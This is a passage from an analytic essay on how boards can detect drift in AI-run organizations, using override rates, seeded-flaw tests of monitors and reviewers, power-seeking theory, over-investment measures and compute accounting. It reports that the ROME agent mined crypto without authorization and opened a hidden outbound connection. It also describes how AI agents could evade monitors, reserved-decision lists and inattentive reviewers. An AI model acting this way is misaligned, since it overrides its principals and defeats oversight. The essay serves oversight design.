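On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Software was placing many of the orders, and regulators badly wanted to know what had happened. This is only an analogy for reconstructing an organization's decisions, because a market isn't an organization with a mandate.

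Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), took almost five months to explain a few minutes of trading on 6 May 2010. They published preliminary findings on 18 May and their main report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The law firm Orrick cites the SEC as saying that dozens of analysts, economists and data technologists spent four months on the trading data. They first had to merge the exchanges' records, because each exchange kept them differently.

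The report focused on an institution that used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion, into an already nervous market. People still drew different conclusions from it. CFTC commissioner Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Senator Carl Levin said, in a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee, that the report had concluded that one large sell order essentially triggered the crash.

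The account changed again in 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, and said this had contributed to the crash. Researchers were still trying to establish the cause nearly six years after the crash, when Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) published *The Flash Crash*, with what they called the first millisecond-by-millisecond analysis of the entire order book, including orders that never led to a trade.

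The record system that followed, the Consolidated Audit Trail, is a database meant to track every order in US-listed shares and share options from start to finish. The SEC proposed it 20 days after the crash, though an SEC official told Markets Media that the agency had largely prepared the proposal beforehand. The SEC (2012) adopted the rule in July 2012 and acknowledged that no single database of orders and trades had existed until then. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking the system over from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

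Such a database would have saved the investigators months of merging files. It can show that a trader cancelled thousands of orders, but not what the trader intended. The logistics company's purchasing log has the same limit.

### Whether human organizations do any better

Large human organizations can't explain many of their decisions either. Employees leave, minutes omit the real argument, and committees approve things for several incompatible reasons. People also misreport their own thinking. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that humans' thinking out loud often, but not always, gives some insight into their reasoning.

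This is a good argument against a fixed threshold. If 60 of every 100 drifted companies couldn't explain a typical purchase, and neither could 50 of every 100 undrifted ones, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2. (These numbers are invented.)

The usual reply is that the trend and the stakes matter more than the share of decisions people can explain at any one time. If the directors could explain 16 of 20 randomly chosen purchases in spring but only 9 of 20 in autumn, something has changed, regardless of how many the average human firm could explain. The cause may still be innocent, but the board can check whether, for example, the one manager who understood fuel contracts has left or staff who rely on AI have generally lost skill.

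Evidence of such a trend is suggestive at best. Bodkin and colleagues found that humans comment less on code in open-source AI projects, and they quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They add that Anthropic's and OpenAI's published figures on automation don't measure whether staff understand the work.

The point about stakes is stronger, since nobody needs to know why one parcel cost 12 cents more to deliver. But dropping the second fuel supplier could leave the vans without diesel, and it contradicts a standing order. It makes sense to examine every decision that involves the mandate or would be hard to undo, and a random sample of ordinary decisions to track the trend.

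AI-run organizations also have an advantage over human ones, because an engineer can rerun a purchasing agent's decision from March with different reliability scores and see what it orders, which nobody can do with a human buyer. A company that keeps the inputs and the model version could therefore learn more about the causes of its decisions than a human firm could. A company that doesn't keep them can't reasonably excuse itself by pointing out that human organizations also struggle to explain their decisions.

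## What a falling rate of human vetoes shows

An engineer can rerun an old decision to find its cause, but the board also needs to know whether anybody would stop a bad decision today. One obvious check is the override rate, the share of the agents' proposals that humans reject, reverse or change. Suppose the logistics company's directors overrode 98 of every 1,000 proposals in January and 36 in June. The rate may have fallen because the agents learned what the board wants, or because the directors stopped reading the proposals.

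### One rate, several causes

Four quantities determine the override rate *O*. Humans review a share *c* of the proposals. A share *q* of all proposals are bad, meaning that a careful director would reject them under the board's standing orders. Reviewers catch a share *s* of the bad proposals they review, and they wrongly reject a share *f* of the good ones. Then

*O* = *c*[*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*]

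The first term in the brackets counts justified vetoes and the second counts mistaken ones. The formula assumes that the proposals people review are no better or worse than the rest.

Suppose the directors review every proposal, so *c* = 1. In January, 10% of the proposals are bad, and the directors reject 80% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. The override rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 9.8%.

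By June the agents might have improved, so that only 2% of their proposals are bad. If the directors still catch 80% of the bad proposals and wrongly reject 2% of the good ones, the veto rate is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.02, or 3.6%. But the agents might not have improved, and 10% of their proposals might still be bad. If the directors have grown inattentive, and now catch 25% of the bad proposals and wrongly reject 1.2% of the good ones, the veto rate is 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.012, which is also 3.6%.

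| Per 1,000 proposals | Override rate | Bad | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9.8% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| June, better proposals | 3.6% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| June, inattentive directors | 3.6% | 100 | 25 | 75 |

The board's dashboard would show the same veto rate in both versions of June, although the inattentive directors let through almost 19 times as many bad proposals. A drop in coverage could also produce this rate. If the directors read as carefully as in January but looked at only 37% of the proposals, they would again veto 3.6%, and about 70 bad proposals per 1,000 would get through. Coverage is easy to check, because software can log which proposals a director opened, though not whether she read them.

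A company with inattentive directors could drift without anybody stopping it, which is why the cause of the fall in vetoes matters. The inattention is not drift in itself, since the directors' agents are exactly as good as they were in January.

The two Junes differ in what Chan and colleagues call the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The idea also applies to a logistics company. The gap narrows when proposals improve, because they need less checking, and widens when directors pay less attention. Chan and colleagues also distinguish the oversight an organization achieves from its capacity for oversight, meaning its expertise, staff and tools, so three directors with plenty of time and knowledge can still sign proposals without reading them.

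Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave more extensive logs than people do, and they can free staff to supervise. But they also produce more work to check, and people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together, such as AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the defects people later find in its output. If vetoes fell at the logistics company, a drop in missed deliveries would suggest better proposals, while a rise would suggest inattentive reviewers. This evidence can arrive late, because a bad fuel contract may take a year to cause a missed delivery.

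### Vetoes that nobody needs to cast

Political scientists have debated the same puzzle for decades in studies of legislatures and government agencies run by people. Carl Friedrich described a "rule of anticipated reactions", by which people adjust what they do to the response they expect. If a purchasing agent expects the directors to refuse a single-supplier contract, it won't propose one, and the directors get their way without a veto. But the rule also applies to the directors, who may stop refusing proposals if they expect the agents to find a way around every refusal.

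Barry Weingast and Mark Moran's *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983) applied this idea to the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. During much of the 1970s, Congress seemed to pay the agency little attention and seldom punished it, and many observers concluded that it was out of control. Weingast and Moran pointed out that an agency that did what its congressional overseers wanted would have the same record, because the overseers would have nothing to punish.

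They looked instead at whether the agency's work changed when its overseers did, and found that the mix of cases it brought followed the political leanings of the Senate subcommittee responsible for it. They argued that Congress cracked down at the end of the decade because the subcommittee had new members who wanted a less active agency, not because the agency had escaped congressional control.

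Terry Moe (1987) criticized this theory of "congressional dominance" for never showing how the committees exercised their control, and for neglecting presidents, courts and the agency's own leaders and staff. The objection is serious because a change in the national mood could shift both the subcommittee and the agency without either controlling the other. A board faces the same difficulty if its agents start favoring cheaper routes just after a cost-cutting director joins. The agents may be following her, or they may be responding to higher fuel prices.

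In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), a study of US presidents, Charles Cameron attributes many vetoes to uncertainty about what the president will accept. If Congress knew exactly, it would have little reason to send a bill the president would veto, except to make a political point. A veto can also win concessions in the next version of a bill. Presidents veto few bills, but the threat of a veto shapes many more.

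Cameron's account suggests two things a board could check. The first is whether the agents fix the problem that led to a refusal. If a director rejects a single-supplier contract because it leaves the vans exposed, the next version should include a backup supplier. The board should worry if the same contract returns with a better-written summary. The second is whether vetoes rise for a while after the board changes its orders or gains new members, since the agents then know less about what it will accept. If the rate stays flat, the agents may have asked the board first, which would be fine, or the new directors may be approving everything.

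These agents differ from a government agency in an important way if they learn from past vetoes. They would then learn what the directors reject in practice, which may be quite different from what the directors would reject if they read carefully. If the directors are inattentive, the agents could learn to make proposals look good without improving them.

### Anthropic's figures

Most of the field data come from Anthropic and concern people supervising its coding agent, Claude Code. These people are mostly software developers working on their own tasks, so the data are only indirect evidence about boards and AI-run organizations.

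Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

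As users gained experience, they refused fewer permissions but interrupted more often, so whether oversight appears to fade or grow depends on which of these an auditor counts. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions could have risen for other reasons; for example, experienced users may attempt harder tasks. People who disliked the tool also probably gave up long before their 750th session, so new and experienced users may differ in more than experience.

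Many interruptions aren't vetoes. In a sample of 500,000, people stepped in to correct the agent or supply missing technical context 32% of the time. In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The agent also stops to ask questions, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When an agent asks before acting, a person who would have overridden it can answer instead, so the override rate falls with no loss of control.

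At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Together, these figures are better evidence that people intervened less because the agent had improved than the falling rate would be alone. However, Claude judged which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded. Software is also unusually easy to test, so the finding may not apply to decisions such as a delivery company's fuel contracts, which can't be run through a test suite before signing.

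In March 2026, users approved 93% of the prompts that asked them to allow a command, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If the two samples are comparable, the refusal rate fell by more than half in five months. The samples may not be comparable, however, and the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands.

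Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual commands, so they were clearly still paying attention to some proposals. The overall rejection rate can also fall just because plans make up a smaller share of proposals. At these rates, users would reject 6.6% of all proposals if one in ten were a plan, but 3.7% if only one in fifty were, without having become any less careful.

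The prompts also cover a smaller share of the agent's actions than before. By June, 62% of users had at some point turned off either all prompts or those for shell commands. In August Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode a classifier, software that sorts safe actions from risky ones, checks each action in place of the user. These users will rarely veto single commands because they will seldom be prompted for approval.

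Anthropic's own agents work under a similar arrangement. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a snapshot of how the company oversees them. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and real-time monitoring blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. A second system examines work the agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent go to people.

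People on this review team therefore read about one flagged transcript in 2,000, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate is at most 0.0001% of the agents' activity. Humans can't override what they never see, so *O* can't exceed *c*, and this team would override at most one transcript in a million however badly the agents behaved. The comparison is a little unfair, because the monitors choose the transcripts that look worst, and other staff direct and check the agents' work as part of their normal jobs. Still, we could learn almost nothing about the agents from the team's override rate.

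The 0.002% figure comes from a software monitor, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the directors' 3.6%. The agents may seldom try anything dangerous, or the monitor may miss most of what they try. The figure also covers only one month, so there is no trend yet. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor these metrics, which would help most if they could also test what the monitors miss.

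### Planting known flaws

A seeded-flaw test measures *s*, the share of bad proposals that reviewers catch, by planting known errors among the real items and counting how many the reviewers find. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, want AI laboratories to run such tests and report the results. They point to two precedents in US regulation. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens that airport staff watch, and medical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they don't know, or face sanctions.

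At the logistics company, the auditor could slip a proposal to drop the second fuel supplier into the directors' queue, with a convincing estimate of the savings, and cancel it if they approve it. Twenty such proposals would be enough to distinguish the two versions of June. On average, directors who catch 80% of bad proposals would reject 16 of the 20, and directors who catch 25% would reject 5. The chance that the careful directors catch ten or fewer is below 1%, and so is the chance that the inattentive ones catch eleven or more.

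Once the auditor knows *s*, she can also estimate how good the agents' real proposals are. With full coverage,

*q* = (justified rejections ÷ all proposals) ÷ *s*

Suppose she reviews the rejected proposals and finds that the directors rightly rejected 25 of every 1,000 proposals submitted. If the directors catch a quarter of planted flaws, those 25 are probably about a quarter of the bad proposals, so around 100 per 1,000 were bad. If she had instead found 16 justified rejections per 1,000 and a catch rate of 80%, only 20 per 1,000 would have been bad.

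She could also re-examine 200 randomly chosen proposals that the directors approved. She should find about one bad proposal among them if the agents have improved, and about 16 if the directors have stopped reading. This method doesn't need planted flaws, but it works only if she can recognize a bad proposal herself.

Anthropic in effect ran a large seeded-flaw test on human approvers. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks, and in each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

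Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with its own product. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, so real users may well be more careful. But the commands were obviously dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated (though not on what), which should have made the task easier. The decline over a session is also consistent with fatigue. If real users also caught only 13.6% of bad commands, a 3% refusal rate would be compatible with any share of bad commands from zero to about 22% (0.03 ÷ 0.136).

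If software like this classifier catches far more bad actions than people do, human vetoes can disappear while the organization stops more bad actions than before. But somebody then has to test the software. Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions, and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, and report that agents at OpenAI have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

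Nobody has published a comparable test of the staff who read what the laboratories' monitors pass on. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic hasn't extensively evaluated this step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. They therefore want a test of the whole chain that counts the planted flaws that get past both software and people. Testing each part separately can make the chain look more reliable than it is. For example, if a monitor flagged 90% of planted flaws, half of those flags reached a person, and the person recognized 80% of the flaws she saw, the chain would catch only 36% of the flaws (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8).

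Seeded-flaw tests probably make reviewers look better than they are. Pistillo and colleagues note that both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A director who hears that the auditor is planting flawed proposals this month will read more carefully that month. Testing at random times throughout the year reduces this problem, though perhaps partly by making directors read more carefully all year, which would presumably be good for the board.

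Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than real ones, because whoever plants a flaw has to know what it is. Suppose the directors catch 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of real ones, and the auditor counts 16 justified rejections per 1,000 proposals. She would conclude from the test that 20 proposals were bad and 4 got through. In fact 40 were bad and 24 got through, six times her estimate. One remedy is to plant copies of real mistakes that the company discovered late, with the names and dates changed.

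### Delays and reserved decisions

Catching a flaw doesn't help much if nobody acts on it. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to remedy. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but another two and a half hours passed before anybody stopped the run. A company that reported only the time from flag to review would have reported three minutes and left out the two and a half hours that followed.

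The time reviewers take to fix a flagged problem can help explain a fall in vetoes. If the agents have improved, reviewers have fewer problems and should fix each one at least as quickly as before. If the reviewers are overwhelmed, delays should grow. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at a laboratory where people review 50 transcripts a week. Clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks at that pace, though the laboratory would surely add staff. The measure can mislead when reviewers dismiss everything at a glance, because the queue then moves quickly. It is therefore best to time only the flags that turned out to be real problems, including planted ones.

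An override rate is also more informative when it covers only important decisions. Humans don't need to review every delivery price, but the logistics company's board might require a human vote on borrowing, dropping a supplier or starting a new line of business. Humans should review 100% of these decisions, which are few enough for an auditor to read them all. Pistillo and colleagues want AI laboratories to publish lists of such decisions, which might include large training runs and the deployment of new models. Anthropic has said that it is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which.

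A person's signature on a decision doesn't guarantee that the person made it. Pistillo and colleagues cite the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) for the general point that principals tend to ratify the options their agents prepare. In a recent trial, people usually chose what a covertly biased AI agent favored. Planting flawed proposals among the decisions reserved for the directors would measure how often they approve proposals they should reject.

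Pistillo and colleagues also want laboratories to report every case in which an agent made a reserved decision itself. The override rate leaves out these cases because the agent made no proposal for anyone to reject. For example, a company could review its agents' loan proposals very well and still not know that they had taken out another loan without asking.

The agents could also get around the list without breaking it. If they gradually move the fuel orders to one supplier over six months, no single order drops the other supplier, so the directors never vote. The list would also have to cover each supplier's share, for example by requiring a vote before one supplier receives more than 70% of a month's fuel orders.

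## Spending on the organization's own growth

If the logistics company's agents borrow money without asking, the board has missed a vote, and the agents also control more money than before. Many writers on AI risk would treat the extra money as a warning in itself. Applied to an organization, their reasoning has three steps:

1. More resources help with most goals.
2. An organization that pursues goals of its own will therefore gather resources.
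3. So an organization that gathers resources nobody can explain probably has goals of its own.

The first step is fairly safe, and the second is disputed. An auditor needs the third, which doesn't follow from the other two.

### From useful resources to hidden goals

The first two steps come from a thesis called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to preserve themselves, protect their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless somebody deliberately counteracted these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list in 2012 and argued that these things would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. For example, even an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers.

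Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this into mathematics. They studied Markov decision processes, which are simple models in which an agent moves between states and each state carries a reward. A list of rewards stands for a goal. The power of a state *s* is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

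POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, with later rewards counting for less by an amount set by γ, a number between 0 and 1. *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

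The main proof relies on symmetry. For example, an agent might end up in any of three states, one of which is being shut down. For every goal that gives shutdown the highest reward, swapping two rewards produces a goal that gives another state the highest reward. If the three rewards differ, shutdown is best under a third of the possible arrangements, so avoiding it is better under the other two-thirds. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, avoiding it is better under 99% of arrangements. Similarly, a company that keeps its surplus can still use it to buy vans or repay a loan next year, but it loses those options if it pays the surplus out.

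The results cover agents that act optimally in finite environments with the right symmetries. Real systems rarely act optimally, although *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends some of the results to nearly optimal behavior. The results also count goals equally, which is questionable because designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to keep their options open, but only conjecture that they tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Applying the results to an organization is also difficult because it consists of many agents and may have no single goal.

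Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* disputes the second step more directly. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes time and usually fails. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. In a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them gains it resources. This differs from the result for Markov decision processes partly because Gallow lets the agent care about the steps it takes as well as the final outcome. For example, an agent that loves calculating pi may dislike spending time buying the computers to do it.

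Gallow does find that such an agent is biased toward actions that leave less to chance, toward keeping its desires, and toward actions that leave it more choices later. These biases can be small. In one illustration with three options, the chances are 38%, 33% and 29% instead of a third each. The bias toward having more choices later sometimes favors gathering resources, but Gallow finds no general bias toward gathering them.

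Others have found further gaps. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also separates the claim that something would be useful from the claim that agents will pursue it. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that no existing account is adequate. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that the strength of these arguments is still being investigated, and add that an AI might want power without wanting it very much, as a state can seek power without destroying its rivals.

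The best reply to Gallow is that nobody picks a company's goals at random. The logistics company's agents have instructions to deliver parcels and make money, and both require vans and cash. This supports the second step for most businesses but weakens the third. If nearly every goal requires more resources, a company that faithfully serves its board will gather them too, so gathering them is weak evidence of whose goals the company serves. The useful sign is therefore growth beyond what the principals' goals require or what they approved.

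Growth beyond an approved limit is also easier to interpret, because if it lasts, it is drift whatever the software wants.

### Bureaus and managers that grow without AI

Human organizations have long faced the same suspicion. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that government bureaus try to maximize their budgets because officials' pay, prestige and influence tend to grow with the budget. A bureau can get a larger budget because it knows its costs better than the legislature does and can present its plan as all or nothing.

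Suppose each of a bureau's weekly inspections costs 6. The first is worth 9.5 to the legislature, and each further inspection is worth 1 less than the one before. The legislature should want four, since the fifth is worth only 5.5. But eight inspections are worth 48 in total and cost 48, so a legislature that must choose between eight and none has no reason to refuse. The bureau then carries out twice the ideal number of inspections, and the last four cancel the net gain of 8 from the first four.

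The evidence for this theory is mixed. Officials commonly ask for larger budgets, but researchers have found only a weak link between an agency's growth and its officials' pay. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials often prefer a small, prestigious office and are happy to hand routine work to others. Niskanen later shifted the emphasis from the total budget to the part officials can spend at their discretion.

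Michael Jensen made a related argument in 1986 about free cash flow, the cash left after a company has funded every project worth its cost. Shareholders would like to have this money, but managers may keep it to expand the company, since a larger company gives them more power and often more pay. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, where companies kept exploring for oil and buying unrelated businesses when the returns didn't justify it.

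Economists have repeatedly found that companies with more cash invest more. This fits Jensen's theory, but the companies may also be using the cash for good projects that banks wouldn't fund. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) partly avoided this problem by studying eleven companies that received money from lawsuits, which shouldn't have given them better projects. The companies mostly kept or spent the money instead of returning it to shareholders. This supports Jensen, though the sample is very small.

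All of this is only an analogy for AI-run organizations. Purchasing agents draw no salary, so the motive that Niskanen and Jensen describe is missing. But they know the company's costs better than its directors do, and they could easily present a board with one large plan and no alternatives. The research also shows that ordinary organizations overspend on growth often enough that this sign would cause many false alarms. Jensen's remedy may transfer better than his explanation. If the board pays out the surplus by default, the agents have to ask for money before they expand.

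### Measuring excess growth

An auditor needs an estimate of how much a company should have grown before saying that it has grown too much. The accounting researcher Scott Richardson proposed a widely used method in 2006. It starts with total investment and subtracts the part that only replaces worn-out assets. In Richardson's sample, the average company's total investment in a year was 13.1% of its assets, with 5.7% going to maintenance and 7.4% to new investment.

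A regression, a formula fitted to data on many companies, then predicts each company's new investment from its growth opportunities, size, cash, past investment and a few other characteristics. Whatever the formula fails to predict counts as over-investment if it is positive and under-investment if it is negative:

over-investment = actual new investment − predicted new investment

If the formula predicts new investments of 60 for a company with assets of 1,000, and the company makes new investments of 74, its over-investment is 14. Richardson found that over-investment was concentrated in the companies with the most free cash flow, as Jensen would expect, and that companies with activist shareholders seemed to over-invest less.

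Bergstresser (2006), in *Discussion of overinvestment of free cash flow*, agreed that investment responds too strongly to cash but saw conceptual and practical problems in Richardson's attempt to identify why. Richardson's measure shows that a company spent more than similar companies would have, but the reason could be a wasteful manager or a good opportunity that the formula doesn't capture.

The measure is built so that over-investment averages zero across the sample, so if every AI-run company expanded too much in the same year, the excess would look normal. Because past investment is one of the predictors, the measure also behaves partly like the rolling price baseline that never set off the board's alarm. If the formula carries half of last year's investment into this year's prediction, an extra 10 of spending raises the next prediction by 5, and the same overspending looks half as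 large in its second year.

The logistics company can't use this regression anyway, because nobody has data on enough similar AI-run companies. Its board does have a budget, though.

Suppose the company has a surplus of 100 this year. The board approved 30 for expansion, and the agents spent 45. The unapproved 15 is 15% of the surplus, but it also puts the agents 50% over budget, which sounds much worse. The board should choose one of these measures in advance and keep to it, since the share of the surplus would double if the surplus halved, even if the agents spent the same amount.

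A rise in demand might explain the extra spending. Assume the board approved 30 because it expected 20% more deliveries, which works out at 1.5 for each percentage point. The spending that demand would explain then depends on how many deliveries the company actually made:

| Rise in deliveries | Expansion this would justify | Spending left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as forecast | 30 | 15 |
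| 24% | 36 | 9 |
| 30% | 45 | 0 |

Real costs rise less smoothly than this. An extra 4% of parcels might fit into the existing warehouse, or the company might have to rent a second one.

The order of events matters too. If the agents rented the second warehouse in March and then cut prices to fill it, the extra deliveries in June are a result of the expansion and can't justify it. Even a 30% rise wouldn't make the extra 15 authorized if the board had set a firm limit of 30. The directors would have good reason to be annoyed but little reason to suspect anything worse, especially if the agents had asked for more money and got no answer. It would be more worrying if the agents went over budget again the next year, after the board had told them to stop.

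### What an AI-run organization could accumulate

A budget covers money, but agents can also gather things that barely appear in the accounts.

| What grows | What an auditor could count | Innocent reason for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Computing that agents allocate themselves | Chip-hours per delivery | Software has replaced some staff |
| Copies of agents | Copies running, and what started each one | A holiday rush |
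| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Active keys, and how many nobody has used lately | New suppliers with their own systems |
| Cash reserves | Cash above the level the board set | A slow season is coming |
| Contracts that make the company hard to replace | Exit fees, length and exclusive terms | A discount for a longer commitment |

If deliveries rise by 20% and chip-hours by 80%, chip-hours per delivery rise by 50% (1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5). The auditor can then ask what the extra computing did. It is best to count hours as well as money, because the price of computing changes quickly, and use can rise a lot while the bill stays flat.

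Credentials are easy to overlook because they remain after use and keeping them costs nothing. An agent that gets access to a supplier's ordering system for one purchase may keep it for years. Long contracts bind the principals. If the agents sign a five-year software contract with a large exit fee, the board could find it too expensive to replace the agents, even though no single year's spending looks unusual.

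A limit on one kind of growth may only move the money elsewhere. A company can hold its surplus, lend it to customers by letting them pay later, buy equipment, buy another company, repay debt or return the money to shareholders. If the board caps spending on warehouses, the agents could stay under the cap and build up cash instead. Richardson's measure wouldn't count that cash as over-investment, so an auditor has to track all these uses together.

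Tracking copies of agents requires records of who started what. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such records for AI laboratories, mainly to verify an agreed slowdown in AI development. The laboratory would log all the computing it uses. Each research job would have an owner and links to the agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it started. An auditor could follow these links from an unexpected job back to the first one and check whether a human approved it.

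The laboratory would then sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities work. A third party would check the results. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too easy to evade, but that extra measures could limit the error to around 6% even if a laboratory tried hard to cheat. The dangers they list include executives who lie, internal conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about, staff who classify work in a flattering way without quite lying, and computing that the laboratory uses elsewhere.

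With an error of 6%, a large secret project would still be detectable, but a small one could stay hidden. At a large laboratory, even a small project could use a lot of computing.

### Anthropic's computing figures

Anthropic published one such split in September 2026, among other oversight measurements. Between 13 and 20 July, about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家. The share was about 12% when counting only the research and development that AI carried out.

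Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. They exclude work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the computing that runs its safety classifiers. Safety research also tends to need less computing than training a new model, so its share of computing doesn't measure the share of effort spent on it. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes, and comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent checks.

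Anthropic chose computing as a measure partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Computing is easier to verify than the quality of oversight, for example, because chips are physical objects that use electricity, and suppliers keep their own records of selling or renting them.

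One week of data can't show a trend, however, and a later change could be hard to interpret. If Anthropic doubled its research computing without changing the amount used for safety research, the safety share would fall from 6% to 3%. The split also shows what the computing was for, but not who decided to use it. A figure for self-directed spending would have to separate computing that people assigned from computing that agents allocated on their own. If Anthropic published both splits every month, along with the shares its leaders had approved, outsiders could at least see whether the agents were moving resources away from what the leaders wanted.

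Total spending would be a poor substitute. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At an annual rate, that is about 90 times the 2023 total. Growth this fast would alarm an auditor at a delivery company, but the owners of a leading AI laboratory may have ordered it.

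### An agent that tried to mine cryptocurrency

In at least one well-documented case, an agent acquired resources that nobody had asked it to acquire. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba were training ROME, an agent for multi-step coding tasks, when it began using their processors to try to mine cryptocurrency, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). It also opened a hidden connection to a computer outside the training system.

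The first warning of the agent's unauthorized crypto mining came from a firewall run by Alibaba's cloud service, which flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The agent's own output hadn't revealed the mining. This is a reason to monitor resources with systems that the agents don't control.

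Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to instrumental convergence. Mining looks like something that thesis would predict, since money is useful for almost anything. According to Cointelegraph's *AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining during training, researchers say*, the researchers said the behavior emerged as the agent explored ways to interact with its environment during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. On this reading, mining was a side effect of training. To show that ROME was seeking money, one would need evidence that it planned to use the coins for something else.

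A single case is also weak evidence of how common such behavior is, because agents that finish their coding tasks and stop don't make the news. Accounts of this case differ slightly even on the basic facts. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), the agent mined cryptocurrency, but most news reports say only that it tried.

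ROME's violations recurred across several training runs, so they were more than a single glitch. But ROME was one model in training, with no board or budget to depart from. In an organization, the same behavior would be much stronger evidence of drift if it continued after someone fixed the obvious cause, or if several agents with different jobs gathered resources that ended up serving the same purpose.

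The logistics company's purchasing agent might start 200 copies of itself one night to compare fuel prices because nobody had set a limit. The engineers then cap it at ten copies. If the number stays at ten, the agent was badly configured, but if the pricing agents start running the other 190 for the purchasing agent, the board should find out why.

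## Checking an organization's reports against independent facts

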